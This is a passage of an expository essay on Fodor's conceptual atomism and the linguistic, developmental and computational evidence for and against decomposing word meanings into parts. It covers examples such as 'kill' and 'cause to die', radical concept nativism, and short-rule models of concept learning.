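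Fodor predicted that a word in one language would rarely mean exactly what a phrase means in another. Stringer thinks such cases are common and cites Pinker's examples from Hebrew, which expresses "show" as "cause to see" and "bring" as "cause to come". But if I telephone you and you come, I have caused you to come without bringing you. If the Hebrew word translates "bring", it means more than its parts do. The gap is clearer in the Persian phrase for "fool", which literally means "make a donkey", since fooling a man doesn't make him a donkey. These examples are good evidence that verbs have grammatical parts but weaker evidence that a verb's meaning is just the combined meaning of its parts.

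### Killing and causing to die

Fodor raised this problem in 1970, when linguists called generative semanticists were deriving "kill" from "cause to die". He gave three reasons against this derivation, each based on a pair of sentences.

- "John caused Bill to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday" is fine, but "John killed Bill on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday" is odd.
- "John caused Bill to die by swallowing his tongue" can mean that Bill swallowed his own tongue. "John killed Bill by swallowing his tongue" can only mean that John did the swallowing.
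- "John caused Mary to die, and it surprised me that she did so" is fine. If we put "killed Mary" in place of "caused Mary to die", the sentence is ungrammatical.

If "kill" contained "die", with the victim as its subject, the two sentences in each pair should behave alike.

Harley's answer to the example about dates is that "caused Bill to die" has two clauses, each with its own tense, so each can have its own date. "Killed" has only one tense. In her analysis of "John opened the door", the two parts describe a single event:

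There is an event e such that CAUSE(John, e) and OPEN(the door, e).

A single event can't happen both on Saturday and on Sunday, just as a dog can't be in the house and on the lawn at the same time.

For the other two examples, Harley changes the analysis so that the inner part is a state, not an event. On this analysis, if "kill" has parts, it is closer to "make dead" than to "cause to die". Phrases with "make" behave like "kill". In "Mary made John sick by eating too much", only Mary can have overeaten, and "Mary made John sick, and it surprised me that he did so" sounds wrong.

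This is a strong reply, because "made John sick" undoubtedly has parts and still fails Fodor's tests. A simple verb would presumably fail them too, so failing them doesn't show whether a verb is simple or complex.

"Kill" is one of the weaker cases for decomposition. In the class handout *Fodor & decomposition*, Harley (2004) suspected that it contains no resulting state and that Fodor was right about this verb. "Melt" is a problem for both sides. Fodor accepted "Floyd melted the glass, and I was surprised that it would do so", which suggests that "melt" contains an event of melting. He still rejected the analysis "cause to melt", because Floyd can cause the glass to melt on Sunday by heating it on Saturday, but he can't melt it on Sunday by heating it on Saturday. Harley's revised template has a state where the "do so" sentence seems to need an event, and she suggests only tentatively that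 listeners convert one into the other.

In the handout, Harley also says what she thinks really bothered Fodor, which is that if the CAUSE in a template doesn't behave like the English verb "cause", someone has to say what it means. She suggests that it means roughly what "make" means in "make sick". That is more informative than Jackendoff's reply that language can't express it, and it makes the analysis testable.

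### Impossible words

In 1993, Kenneth Hale and Samuel Jay Keyser also looked for hidden structure in verbs, by asking which verbs could not exist. They derived the verb "saddle" from a phrase like PUT A SADDLE ON, and "sing" from DO A SONG. On their account, a noun can merge into the verb only from certain positions in the phrase. "They boxed the salt" can mean that they put the salt in the box, but "they salted the box" can't mean exactly that. In their structure for putting salt in a box, BOX is close enough to the verb to merge with it, but SALT isn't.

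The rule also bars a subject from merging into the verb. English forms "calve", "lamb" and "foal" from nouns for the offspring, but it has no matching verbs formed from nouns for the mothers. Nobody says "it cowed a calf" to mean that a cow had a calf. Hale and Keyser took such gaps as evidence that verbs contain phrases.

Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore attacked this reasoning in *Impossible Words?*. A rule against merging only stops people from making the verb out of a phrase, so a language could still have a simple verb with the same meaning. If no language could, the rule doesn't explain why. Replying that any verb with that meaning must come from a phrase assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

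The philosopher Kent Johnson defended the arguments in 2004, and Fodor and Lepore replied in *Impossible Words* (2005). *Impossible Words Again* finds that the exchange settled nothing. It argues that structure in words is the best explanation of the gaps, though the gaps don't prove that words have structure. That seems a fair standard, since atomists also rely on inductive arguments when they cite the failure of definitions. The gap recurs with cows, ewes and mares, so it probably isn't an accident. But these examples involve verbs that speakers make from nouns. An atomist could grant that the verb "saddle" contains the concept SADDLE without conceding anything about "keep" or "break".

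### Wanting a beer

James Pustejovsky's book *The Generative Lexicon* (1995) gave nouns internal structure as well. His entry for a noun can include what the thing is for, so a general rule can derive that someone who wants a beer wants to drink it. Entries also record whether something is an artifact. This explains why baking a cake creates one while baking a potato only cooks it, although "bake" has the same sense in both.

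Fodor and Lepore replied that the entry for "dog" need only state that it means DOG. They thought "bake a cake" was ambiguous between making a cake and heating one, since you can put a finished cake back in the oven. They did accept a rule that wanting something means wanting to have it. Unlike Pustejovsky's, their rule is the same for every noun, so applying it doesn't require analyzing the noun's meaning.

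The computer scientist Yorick Wilks answered them in *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back* (1999). He points out that nobody calls warming up a finished cake baking it, and that someone who wants a rest doesn't want to possess one. He also thinks an entry like "'dog' means DOG" is useless. A German who reads its translation learns nothing about dogs, and since an ordinary English dictionary lists 24 entries for "dog", "'dog' means DOG" doesn't specify which of them DOG is.

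Wilks seems right about the cake, but his complaint about the entry assumes that it is meant to explain the word to somebody. For Fodor, DOG gets its meaning from its link with dogs, and the entry only connects the word to the concept. The point about the 24 entries is fair, but an atomist can accept several concepts for one word, as Fodor does for "bank".

Wilks comes surprisingly close to Fodor on the larger question. He denies that there is a firm line between a word's entry and knowledge of the world, and thinks it hardly matters which one the fact that people drink beer belongs in. An atomist can agree that people use this fact to understand "John wants a beer" and say that they keep it in their mental file on beer.

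Harley's work on "want" supports a version of Fodor and Lepore's rule. "John wants the car for a week" means that he wants to have it for a week, so "for a week" must apply to a hidden element, not to the wanting. That element can't be the English verb "have", because wanting a kiss is wanting to get one, not to have one. Harley proposes a more abstract element that also occurs in "have", "get" and "give". This would explain why all three verbs can be used with "the creeps", but "own" can't.

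### New verbs for children

If verbs have grammatical parts, children have to work out which parts each verb has. They make mistakes with "pour" and "fill" until they are eight or nine. Adults say "pour water into the glass" and "fill the glass with water", but children sometimes say "pour the glass with water" or "fill water into the glass".

Stringer's explanation is that children know the grammatical rule from the start but get parts of the meanings of particular verbs wrong. The rule is that a verb that describes how something moves takes the moving thing as its object, while a verb that describes a change takes the thing that changes. A child who thinks filling always involves pouring will include MANNER in FILL and treat "fill" like "pour".

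To test this, he taught two invented verbs to 24 children and 12 adults. "Pooking" was what a toy professor did when a hidden magnet in his base pushed a wheel into a hole without touching it. "Ziking" was putting a foil-covered hat on a toy called Charlie, which made Charlie's head flash and beep. Stringer used only the "-ing" forms, so the participants had no sentences to copy. He then asked each participant three questions about each event. One was neutral, one drew attention to the thing that moved, and one to the place it went.

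| Group | Answers with the wheel as the object of "pooking" | Answers with Charlie or his head as the object of "ziking" |
|---|---|---|
| 12 children aged 2 to 4 | 97% | 94% |
| 12 children aged 5 to 6 | 100% | 78% |
| 12 adults | 100% | 100% |

The youngest child, at two years and ten months, gave the expected answer all six times. The lower figure for the older children comes from only three of them. The samples were small, but the contrast between the verbs was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). In 1991, Jess Gropen and colleagues had found the same preferences, though weaker, with other invented verbs. In their better-controlled experiment, the youngest group put the moving thing first in only 53% of answers about the manner verb.

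Stringer takes his result as evidence against atomism. It shows that small children notice whether a verb describes a manner or a change and use this to build sentences. But a child could have a simple concept POOK, believe that pooking is a way of moving things, and use that belief to build sentences. Fodor similarly replies to arguments from grammar in general that even if a feature of a word affects its grammar, this doesn't show that the concept is made up of such features.

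By itself, this reply doesn't explain why only some beliefs affect grammar. Children believe many things about an event, including its colour and how funny it was, and Stringer notes that no known grammar is sensitive to colour or temperature. If verbs have a few special parts, it is clear why only these matter to grammar. An atomist has to add that only certain beliefs can affect grammar, or that each verb has grammatical labels that are not part of the concept. Neither addition is absurd, but the evidence doesn't suggest either.

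### Saying the silent parts

Other errors that children make seem to reveal the parts of concepts more directly. Guasti, Alexiadou and Sauerland (2023), in *Undercompression errors as evidence for conceptual primitives*, collect such errors from existing studies. They propose that thoughts contain parts that adults don't pronounce, and that small children sometimes pronounce them because they haven't yet learned what to leave out.

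The example for verbs comes from French. Between the ages of two and about four and a half, some children add "faire" ("make") to verbs that already involve a causer. A child of two years and two months said "on va le cacher" ("we will hide him") and then "on va le faire cacher" ("we will make him hide"), meaning the same thing both times. Researchers ruled out that these children thought "cacher" meant being hidden. The children also used "faire" correctly elsewhere, and mostly made the error with verbs that already have a causer. If the concept HIDE contains CAUSE, the children may be pronouncing CAUSE as "faire".

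Comprehension seems to show the same thing. Japanese children aged four to six heard a sentence meaning that a monkey had someone open a box. In 60% of cases they took it to mean that the monkey itself opened the box, as if the suffix for "make" only expressed the causation already in the verb "open".

Guasti and colleagues find similar errors with other words. German children say "mit ohne Butter" ("with without butter"), and Italian children say "con senza burro", which fits the idea that WITHOUT consists of NOT and WITH. The researchers' theory also treats SMALL as NOT BIG, so children should sometimes say "not big" for "small", but the researchers know of no evidence on whether they do. One Italian study gives the theory some support. From the age of four, children used words like "big" as adults do, but even five-year-olds differed from adults on words like "small".

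This evidence may not prove much. Guasti and colleagues predict only that such errors will sometimes occur, so their prediction is hard to disprove. Children may also have heard the double causative, which some varieties of French allow. Guasti and colleagues argue that slips of the tongue and limits of memory explain why children fail to leave something out, but not what they add. They describe their evidence as encouraging but far from conclusive.

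Even a child who says the same thing twice may just be expressing something she knows. Adults talk about "free gifts", which shows that they know gifts are free, but that is weak evidence that GIFT contains FREE. The French error is better evidence that concepts have parts, because children add "make" only to a particular group of verbs, not to every verb they believe involves causing. But the children who make this error are still learning the verbs, so adults might think with a single symbol where a two-year-old uses several.

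### Roots

Harley accepts the grammatical evidence and still thinks Fodor is largely right. On her view, grammar builds verbs from a root and a few general elements, such as CAUSE, BECOME and HAVE. The evidence doesn't bear on whether the root has parts, and she calls Fodor's arguments against decomposing roots "unassailable". She thinks an atomist could accept a silent CAUSE in "John opened the door" as easily as a silent plural in "the sheep are restless". The atomist would only have to say that simple concepts correspond to roots, not whole words.

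This is a bigger problem for atomists than the comparison with "sheep" suggests. Anyone who thinks that John opened the door would be using the concept CAUSE, as decomposers have always said, and this would also apply to hundreds of other verbs. Fodor allowed a few dozen exceptions to atomism, and these verbs would be a large family of exceptions. Salo (2003), in *Causatives and the Empty Lexicon*, tries to avoid the problem by treating causation as part of the logical form of the sentence rather than of any word in it. The verb then remains simple, but the thought the sentence expresses still involves causation.

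Simple concepts may not belong to roots either. Acquaviva and Panagiotidis (2012), in *Lexical decomposition meets conceptual atomism*, argue that roots often have no meaning of their own. The root "-ceive" has no identifiable meaning common to "receive" and "conceive". A Greek root found in many words about law also occurs in a verb meaning "think" and in a noun, formed from that verb, meaning "coin". In Russian, the root "tsvet" occurs in the words for both "colour" and "flower". English speakers can say "cook a meal" and "cook up a scheme", but not "cook a scheme". On this view, a concept attaches to the whole word, and a word with many grammatical parts can express a concept that has no parts. The word's grammatical structure still limits which concepts it can express. If the grammar of "kill" includes a causer, the verb has to express some kind of causing, but the concept KILL need not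 contain the concept CAUSE.

The view that a word with parts can express a concept without parts seems right for "receive", whose parts mean nothing. It is less convincing for "open". "John opened the door again" can mean that the door was once more open. This would be hard to explain if "opened" expressed only a simple relation between John and the door, because "again" would have no separate state to apply to. So the thoughts that people express with "open" probably contain a separate part for the door's state. The evidence for separate parts is much weaker for "kill", and there is almost none for nouns such as "bottle".

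Even where the templates are right, they eliminate few primitives, because almost every verb still needs its own root, just as words needed their own distinguishers in Katz and Fodor's theory. A child who has CAUSE and BECOME still has to get the concepts BROKEN and SHATTERED from somewhere else.

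## Whether a concept without parts can be learned

If BROKEN and SHATTERED have no parts, a child can't build them from concepts she already has. Fodor concluded that she doesn't learn them. For years he defended what philosophers call radical concept nativism, the view that nearly all lexical concepts are innate, even BROCCOLI and CARBURETTOR. The best-known objection to atomism is that it leads to this view.

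In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis (2002) work out how many innate concepts the view would require. Americans leave high school knowing about 60,000 words, or ten new words for every day of their lives, so each of them would need at least that many innate concepts. The full stock would be far larger, because a child can learn the words of any language and people keep coining new ones. The inventor of the modem, for example, would have had the concept MODEM since birth, at least in some dormant form.

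Putnam objected that evolution could not have foreseen carburettors and bureaucrats, so the concepts of them cannot be innate. Laurence and Margolis reply that this is a reason to reject the conclusion that they are innate, but it doesn't show where the argument for that conclusion goes wrong. Similarly, walking across a room shows that Zeno was wrong to argue that motion is impossible, but it doesn't show where his argument fails.

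### Learning as testing a guess

For Fodor, not every way of acquiring a concept counts as learning it. If someone got the concept SATURN from a blow to the head, or from seeing a swan for the first time, she wouldn't have learned it. When people learn something, their experience gives them evidence for it. The only process Fodor could think of that fits this description is forming and testing a hypothesis.

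Psychologists have run many experiments on what they call concept learning. Someone looks at cards with coloured shapes, says which are "flurg", and finds out each time whether she was right. She may guess at first that the flurg cards are the ones with circles, give this up when a red circle turns out not to be flurg, and finally settle on the green ones. But she must already have had the concept GREEN to make that guess, so she has learned what a made-up word means rather than a new concept.

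Fodor thinks the same holds outside the laboratory, and his best-known argument generalises from such cases.

1. To learn a concept is to test hypotheses about what it applies to.
2. The correct hypothesis has to express whatever the concept expresses.
3. If the concept is primitive, no combination of the learner's other concepts expresses this, so she needs the concept itself to form the hypothesis.
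4. So nobody can learn a primitive concept.
5. Most lexical concepts are primitive.
6. So people don't learn most lexical concepts.

Only step 5 depends on atomism. Fodor says that empiricists from Locke onwards accepted the other steps and assumed that people don't learn their simplest ideas.

Rule and Piantadosi point out that statistical models of learning seem to face the same difficulty. A learner that assigns a probability to each hypothesis can revise the probabilities as evidence comes in, but this doesn't add new hypotheses. Training a neural network changes the strengths of its connections, within a range that its designer fixed beforehand. The comparison seems weaker for networks, because a network that could reach certain strengths doesn't represent them in advance, any more than a lump of clay contains a picture of each shape it could take. If people can learn concepts the way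 networks change their connection strengths, step 1 is false.

### From CARBURETTOR to GREEN OR TRIANGULAR

Fodor published the argument in several versions, and they don't all depend on atomism.

| Year | Conclusion | Does it assume that most lexical concepts are primitive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Nobody can learn a system of concepts with more expressive power than the one she has | No |
| 1981 | Nearly all lexical concepts are unlearned | Yes |
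| 2008 | Nobody can learn any concept, simple or complex | No |

Expressive power is the range of contents that a system can express. If a learner builds a new concept out of old ones, its content was already within that range, and the 1975 argument implies that she can't learn new primitives. Rule and Piantadosi compare her to someone writing Python programs, which don't add to what Python can express. The limit would remain even if every lexical concept had a definition, because the primitives in the definitions would set it. Pinker, who believes that word meanings have parts, compares the mind to a typewriter that can produce any number of English sentences but no Hebrew letters.

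Fodor defended this conclusion in a 1975 debate between Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that children construct increasingly powerful systems of thought. *Ever since language and learning*, a later defence of Chomsky's side, claims that subsequent research supports Fodor as well as Chomsky. But that research was about grammar and evolution, so it bears only indirectly on concepts. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) replies that a system might gain power by reorganising itself rather than by combining what it already has, and uses a small neural network as an example.

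In 1975, Fodor still allowed that most lexical concepts might be complex, in which case a child could learn BACHELOR by combining UNMARRIED and MAN. As Cain explains, by 1981 Fodor thought this was hopeless as a general account, because so few lexical concepts have definitions. Even for BACHELOR, he had to explain how a child could learn a concept that she already needed to form her hypothesis. He suggested that the mind might keep untried combinations separate. A person could then use one in hypotheses, but couldn't reason or remember with it until she had confirmed it.

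Fodor proposed that primitive concepts are triggered, meaning that an experience makes a concept available without being evidence for anything. Empiricists had always said something like this about sensory concepts, since a person who sees red things doesn't acquire RED by inference. Fodor extended the idea to concepts like CARBURETTOR. Chomsky was sympathetic. He argued that children pick up a word after hearing it only once or a few times, often in confusing circumstances, so they must already have the concept. But children might also learn words this fast if they were quick to form new concepts. Fodor ended his 1981 essay by saying that he was not convinced himself.

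Fodor later decided that the argument didn't need step 5. In a talk in the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), he reasoned that anyone who can think about the property of being a bachelor has the concept BACHELOR. Suppose BACHELOR is the concept UNMARRIED MAN. To confirm this, a learner has to think about the property of being an unmarried man, so she already has the concept. *LOT 2* (2008) makes the same point with GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. Nobody can test whether certain things are the green or triangular ones without thinking of things as green or triangular. He concluded that the whole idea of concept learning is confused.

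Fodor thought psychologists had missed this because they treated having a concept as a skill, usually skill at sorting. A person who can't sort bottles from vases can obviously learn to. Fodor answered that people sort bottles by thinking about which things are bottles, and that they can think about plenty of things they can't sort. Putnam, for example, could think about elms without being able to pick them out.

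If the 2008 argument is sound, a child can't learn BOTTLE whether or not the concept has parts, so learning is no more of a problem for atomism than for the view that concepts have parts.

### Learning a dance

In reply, Margolis and Laurence's *Learning Matters* (2011) describes a dancer who misses the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with a sequence of eight moves. At the next class, she watches from the side and tries to represent the sequence to herself. She gets it wrong, watches again and corrects it, until she sees that only one move is missing. She is sure of this last correction before she puts the whole sequence together in her mind. All her evidence therefore came before she had the complex concept, so the way she learned it was not circular.

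A less confident dancer would put the sequence together and then watch once more to check it. She has the concept before she finishes testing it, as Fodor says she must. But learning takes time, and Margolis and Laurence see no reason why she should acquire the concept only at the end. Fodor's premise implies that a learner has the concept when she tests it, but she could still have acquired it after she began learning.

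Fodor could say that the learner had the concept all along, because she was able to combine its parts. By that standard, though, everyone already has every phrasal concept they could ever put together. Rule and Piantadosi describe a related point by the philosopher Michael Deigan. A learner who generates hypotheses at random might take a very long time to hit on the same one twice. Until she stores the concept under a label, she can't reliably think it, so in a good sense she doesn't have it yet.

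Margolis and Laurence also argue that people learn complex concepts without testing hypotheses. Someone who has BLACK and SWAN and sees a black swan for the first time will form BLACK SWAN on the spot. A student can learn the concept of a valid argument by listening to a logic teacher define it. Fodor might insist that they test hypotheses without noticing. But the person looking at the swan doesn't need to ask which concept it falls under and then look for further evidence.

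These replies seem to defeat the 2008 argument, but that makes things worse for atomists, because a defender of definitions can again explain how a child learns BACHELOR, and an atomist can't explain BOTTLE in the same way. Dropping step 1 doesn't help atomists either. As Laurence and Margolis show, Fodor could argue that most lexical concepts are innate without mentioning hypotheses. Leaving aside miracles and futuristic surgery, a person either constructs a concept from primitives or has it innately. Nobody constructs a concept that has no parts, and most lexical concepts have none, so most are innate. An atomist who wants to avoid this conclusion has to find another way of getting a concept.

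### Why doorknobs?

Cowie notes in *Mad Dog Nativism* that Fodor retracted his radical nativism in *Concepts* (1998), although nobody had answered his arguments against learning. His new position was that most lexical concepts are neither learned nor innate. This combination is possible, since people who catch flu have neither learned it nor been born with it.

But the new position makes it hard to explain why people typically get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs. If they learn it, the explanation is easy, because doorknobs are a good source of evidence about doorknobs. If experience merely triggers the concept, the trigger could be anything, and it's unclear why it is usually a doorknob and not, for example, a giraffe.

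Fodor's solution was to propose that being a doorknob consists in striking minds like ours in a certain way, so that people who encounter typical doorknobs acquire a concept of that property. Being funny is perhaps a clearer example. If a funny joke is just one that amuses people like us, we don't need to explain why funny jokes, rather than others, amuse us.

This is more plausible for jokes than for doorknobs, since a thing seems to be a doorknob because someone made it for opening a door. It is even less plausible for zebras, which would be zebras even if there were no people. Margolis and Laurence object that one could "explain" how children learn English in the same way, by saying that English sentences are whatever makes minds like ours understand English, which would leave out everything we want to know about how children learn it.

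In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor added a two-stage mechanism. A person who meets several doorknobs first learns a stereotype of them, which for Fodor isn't yet the concept. A brain process then takes her from the stereotype to a symbol that is linked, or "locked", to the property of being a doorknob. Fodor suggested picturing this process as a landscape of attractors, in which a stereotype close enough to a certain point would lead to a certain concept, as a ball near a valley rolls into it. He insisted that this is a fact about brain tissue and not a matter for psychology. A review of *LOT 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called the account "an obscure mysticism".

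The two stages explain why giraffes don't produce DOORKNOB, since nobody learns a doorknob stereotype from giraffes. But Margolis and Laurence think that Fodor can't consistently include the first stage. If all learning is hypothesis testing, then by his own argument people can't learn stereotypes, because they would need to have the right stereotype to test it. If people can learn stereotypes in some other way, they may be able to learn concepts that way too. This objection seems right, and it is hard to see how Fodor could answer it without giving up his argument against learning.

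The second stage also doesn't easily explain why people with similar stereotypes have different concepts. Many people have much the same stereotype for gerbils as for hamsters, but they still have two concepts. People in different cultures largely agree on the best examples of basic colours but draw the boundaries in different places, and children acquire the local boundaries. If the brain turned stereotypes into concepts, these children should all end up with the same colour concepts. Nobody has encountered an example of purgatory from which to form a stereotype. People get the concept PURGATORY from sermons and books, and only by understanding them.

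Fodor could say that people who can't tell gerbils from hamsters rely on others who can. That fits his general account of how concepts get their meaning, but relying on someone else's judgment is a psychological process, not just a neural one.

Others have looked for a process between hypothesis testing and triggering. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees with Fodor that people don't generally get concepts by confirming definitions, but argues that the experiences that lead to a concept are not arbitrary and that the mind processes them. *Not Rational, But Not Brutely Causal Either* (2020) proposes a third category, "intelligible-causal" processes, as a better answer to the doorknob puzzle than Fodor's.

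### How a child could get ZEBRA

Laurence and Margolis have the most detailed proposal of this kind. They start with a theory of what it takes to have a concept, then ask how a child could meet its conditions. They illustrate this with Fodor's own theory, on which having ZEBRA requires a symbol with the right causal link to zebras. As with cats, a person can maintain this link by knowing what the animals look like and assuming that they share a hidden nature. A child could therefore acquire the concept by acquiring a new symbol and the knowledge that links it to zebras.

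They cite experiments showing that young children have the abilities this would require. In one, two-and-a-half-year-olds saw a T-shaped piece of brass pipe that the experimenter called a "blicket". Asked for another blicket, they chose a T-shaped pipe of a different material over bits of brass pipe. When the new word named a substance instead, they chose by material. In another experiment, three-year-olds learned that a large wooden U-shape was a "dax". They accepted as daxes 95% of objects with the same shape but only 60% of objects with different shapes.

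Children also seem to look beyond appearances. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds what would happen if someone removed a dog's blood and bones, or its fur. The children were more likely to say it would stop being a dog if it lost its insides. They didn't think either the inside or the outside mattered much for things like jars. Depending on the type of question, 65% to 93% of their answers were correct.

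Suppose that a child sees a zebra for the first time. Its movements suggest that it is an animal, so her mind introduces a new symbol for it. She stores the animal's shape with the symbol, then its stripes and movement, and assumes that other animals of its kind share whatever is inside it. The next zebra she sees will make her use the symbol again. A horse painted with stripes might too, until she found out about the paint. She now has the concept ZEBRA, and she acquired it without testing a hypothesis about what it applies to. The concept wasn't innate and merely triggered by the zebra either, because the same abilities would have given her a different concept if she had met a giraffe.

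In 2008, Fodor raised three objections to this account. One concerns pairs of concepts that apply to the same things, such as WATER and H2O. He thought that only the hypothesis a learner had confirmed could explain why she acquired one and not the other. Margolis and Laurence reply that the two concepts can be different symbols, which is how Fodor himself distinguishes them.

He also argued that the child learns facts about zebras but merely acquires the concept. Some ancient Greeks could think about stars even though they believed stars were holes in the fabric of the heavens. A person might even become able to think about planets because being dropped on her head gave her a theory of them. Margolis and Laurence answer that such flukes don't affect the ordinary case, in which a child gets accurate information about zebras by looking at them. The Greeks' case doesn't seem to be much of a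 fluke anyway. They knew from looking at the stars what they looked like, which was probably enough to link their thoughts to the stars despite their mistake.

Finally, Fodor demanded a definition of learning that would include this process. Margolis and Laurence find it ironic that he of all people should ask for one. They note that learning a phone number by rote doesn't involve testing any hypothesis. The case of the child and the zebra shares the features of typical learning, in which a person's mind changes in response to the world, through a system whose function is to change in that way, and what she experienced is relevant to what she ends up with.

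It hardly matters whether we call this learning. If the account is right, the child lacked ZEBRA before she saw zebras and has it now because she saw them, so we need not conclude that concepts like CARBURETTOR are innate. The more serious doubts are about how far the account extends. It inherits the problems of Fodor's theory of meaning, though Laurence and Margolis think other theories could take its place. It also works best for kinds of animal. A doorknob has no hidden nature, although a child could perhaps record its shape and what people do with it. KEEP is much harder, because keeping has no typical look. People keep promises, secrets and chickens, and it isn't clear what a child would store with her new symbol to link it to all of these.

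### How much is innate

A child needs some abilities to start with in order to acquire ZEBRA, and researchers disagree about how many. At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler proposed about 16 innate spatial primitives, such as CONTAINER, CONTACT and START OF PATH. She thinks that babies pay attention to how things move and redescribe what they see in these simpler terms. Their first concept of an animal is of something that starts moving without contact, moves rhythmically and interacts with other things from a distance. Because the baby is only describing what is in front of her, she is not testing a hypothesis. On Mandler's account, a seven-month-old who looks at a dog thinks ANIMAL, and acquires DOG many months later.

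Mandler offers this as a partial defence of definitions. A baby's ANIMAL more plausibly has parts than an adult's DOG does. But her account doesn't solve the atomist's problem, because the spatial primitives are innate and the later step from ANIMAL to DOG still needs explaining. Being furry and barking would distinguish most dogs from most other animals, but that is again a stereotype rather than a definition.

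Laurence and Margolis (2024), in *The Building Blocks of Thought*, argue for a much richer starting point, on which many concepts in many areas of thought are either innate or the product of specialised learning mechanisms. They defend this with seven arguments that together make it the best explanation of the evidence. Their 2011 paper listed likely innate concepts, including some to do with objects, causes, time, number, predators, kinship and status, but CARBURETTOR would not be on such a list. The last part of the book argues against Fodor's claim that nobody can learn new concepts, so one can reject his nativism without holding that the mind starts out nearly empty.

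### Sandwiches and numbers

In the zebra example, the child seems to need a thought like "an animal of the same kind as that one". This complex thought picks out zebras, so a follower of Fodor could say that her new symbol only abbreviates something she could already express and gives her no new expressive power.

Weiskopf's account of new symbols addresses this. As Rule and Piantadosi summarize it, a person may first think of sandwiches indirectly, as THE THING I HAD FOR LUNCH. Her mind can then introduce a simple symbol, SANDWICH, for what the description picks out. If she has pizza tomorrow, the description will apply to pizza but the symbol will still apply to sandwiches. Being a sandwich is a different property from being what she had for lunch, so Weiskopf concludes that she can now represent a property she couldn't represent before.

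That is persuasive if the lunch description is all she had. But she could probably also think of sandwiches as the kind of food she had for lunch on that particular day, which would still pick out sandwiches even if her lunches changed. If so, the symbol saves effort without extending what she can express. The symbol also needs something to keep it linked to sandwiches after she has forgotten the lunch. Knowing what sandwiches look like would be enough, so Weiskopf's account may need something like Laurence and Margolis's as well.

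The psychologist Susan Carey gives a different example of a gain in power, the concepts of whole numbers. She thinks children first memorise "one, two, three, four" as a string of empty words. They can separately represent small sets of objects, and they gradually match the first few words to sets of the right size. They then notice an analogy between the list and the sets, in which moving to the next word corresponds to adding one thing. Extending the analogy gives them numbers far beyond any set they could represent before. Carey calls this process bootstrapping.

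The philosopher Georges Rey replies that these children already had the ability to express number concepts and only needed to use it. He accepts that bootstrapping increases what he calls a child's functioning psychological expressive power, the range of thoughts she can actually use, but holds that her semantic expressive power, the range her system of concepts could ever express, stays the same. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a blog post defending Fodor, argues more generally that induction needs a set of hypotheses to choose from, so it can't enlarge that set.

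Rey seems right that the analogy relies on concepts the child already has, such as NEXT and ONE MORE. The result also looks like a definition, with SEVEN as one more than SIX. Carey's example is therefore good evidence that children can learn a concept that changes how they think, but not that they can learn a primitive one. Number words may have definitions, as kinship terms do.

A symbol could also get its meaning from its place in a system, which Sterelny thinks is the best way to rescue concept learning. A physics student can introduce a new symbol for mass and learn how it relates to other quantities, for instance that force equals mass times acceleration. She doesn't need to define mass first, and MASS can be a symbol without parts. This would also work for GRAVITY and PURGATORY, which people learn along with a body of theory or doctrine. Fodor can't accept this account because it makes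 a concept's meaning depend on inferences, but an atomist with a different theory of meaning can. So some of the difficulty about learning comes from Fodor's theory of meaning, not from the claim that concepts lack parts.

Rey's distinction also makes the limit on expressive power look less alarming. If a child's semantic expressive power includes every thought she could eventually have with the abilities she starts with, then of course learning can't increase it. The same would be true of a child whose concepts all had definitions. In this sense, a two-year-old who has never thought about the number seven can already express it, because she could later learn what it is.

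## Concepts as programs built from simpler computations

A programming language also has fixed expressive power, but people keep writing programs in it that do new things. Many cognitive scientists now think of a concept as a small program that the mind builds from a few basic operations. On this view, learning is a search for a short program that fits what the learner has seen. This is the current form of the view that concepts are built from simpler parts, though in some versions those parts are not themselves concepts.

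### Building LIFT

In 1996, Siskind published a computer model of how children learn words. As Rule and Piantadosi describe it, the learner starts with primitives such as CAUSE, GO, UP and ON. She can combine them into GO(x, UP), meaning that x goes up, or ON(TABLE), and combine the results again into GO(x, ON(TABLE)). One of the things she can build is a concept for "lift":

LIFT(x, y) = CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP))

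On this definition, x lifts y when x causes y to go up. A child who hears "lift" while her father raises a box might consider this definition and a simpler one, GO(y, UP). If nobody says "lift" when a balloon rises by itself, she has some reason to prefer the longer one.

Apart from the notation, this is a traditional definition, and it faces the usual kind of counterexample. Someone who frightens a pigeon into the air causes it to go up but doesn't lift it. The computational approach adds an exact account of how a learner could choose between definitions.

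### Short rules are easier to learn

Suppose the amoebas of one species have large nuclei, some filled and some unfilled. The description "large and filled, or large and unfilled" uses four features, but every nucleus is either filled or unfilled, so "large" is enough. Now suppose they instead have either large, filled nuclei or small, unfilled ones. The shortest description is "large and filled, or small and unfilled", so this concept has a length of four, while the first has a length of one.

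*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested whether concepts with longer descriptions are harder to learn. Participants studied amoebas of this sort for 10 to 20 seconds and then sorted them from memory. Across 41 types of concept, they made more mistakes as the shortest description got longer. They also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups on the screen. Together, the two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

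The size of the group may also explain the old finding that people learn rules with "and" more easily than rules with "or". "Large and filled" picks out one of four kinds of amoeba, and "large or filled" picks out three. The two rules are equally long, so people may find "and" easier only because it picks out the smaller group.

Feldman's lengths were partly estimates, because finding the shortest description can take too much computation. For six well-known types of concept, his lengths were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matched their order of difficulty for people. But Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, give a description of the third type with only four features. For amoebas, it covers the small ones with one nucleus and the unfilled ones with two. People find this type harder than the second, which is also four features long,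 perhaps because they must keep track of three different features instead of two. So length seems to matter, but it doesn't fully explain difficulty. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond concepts of this restricted kind.

Goodman, Feldman and colleagues turned the preference for short rules into a model of learning. Before the learner sees any examples, the model assigns each rule a probability, which is lower for longer rules. It then divides a rule's probability by a fixed factor for each example the rule gets wrong.

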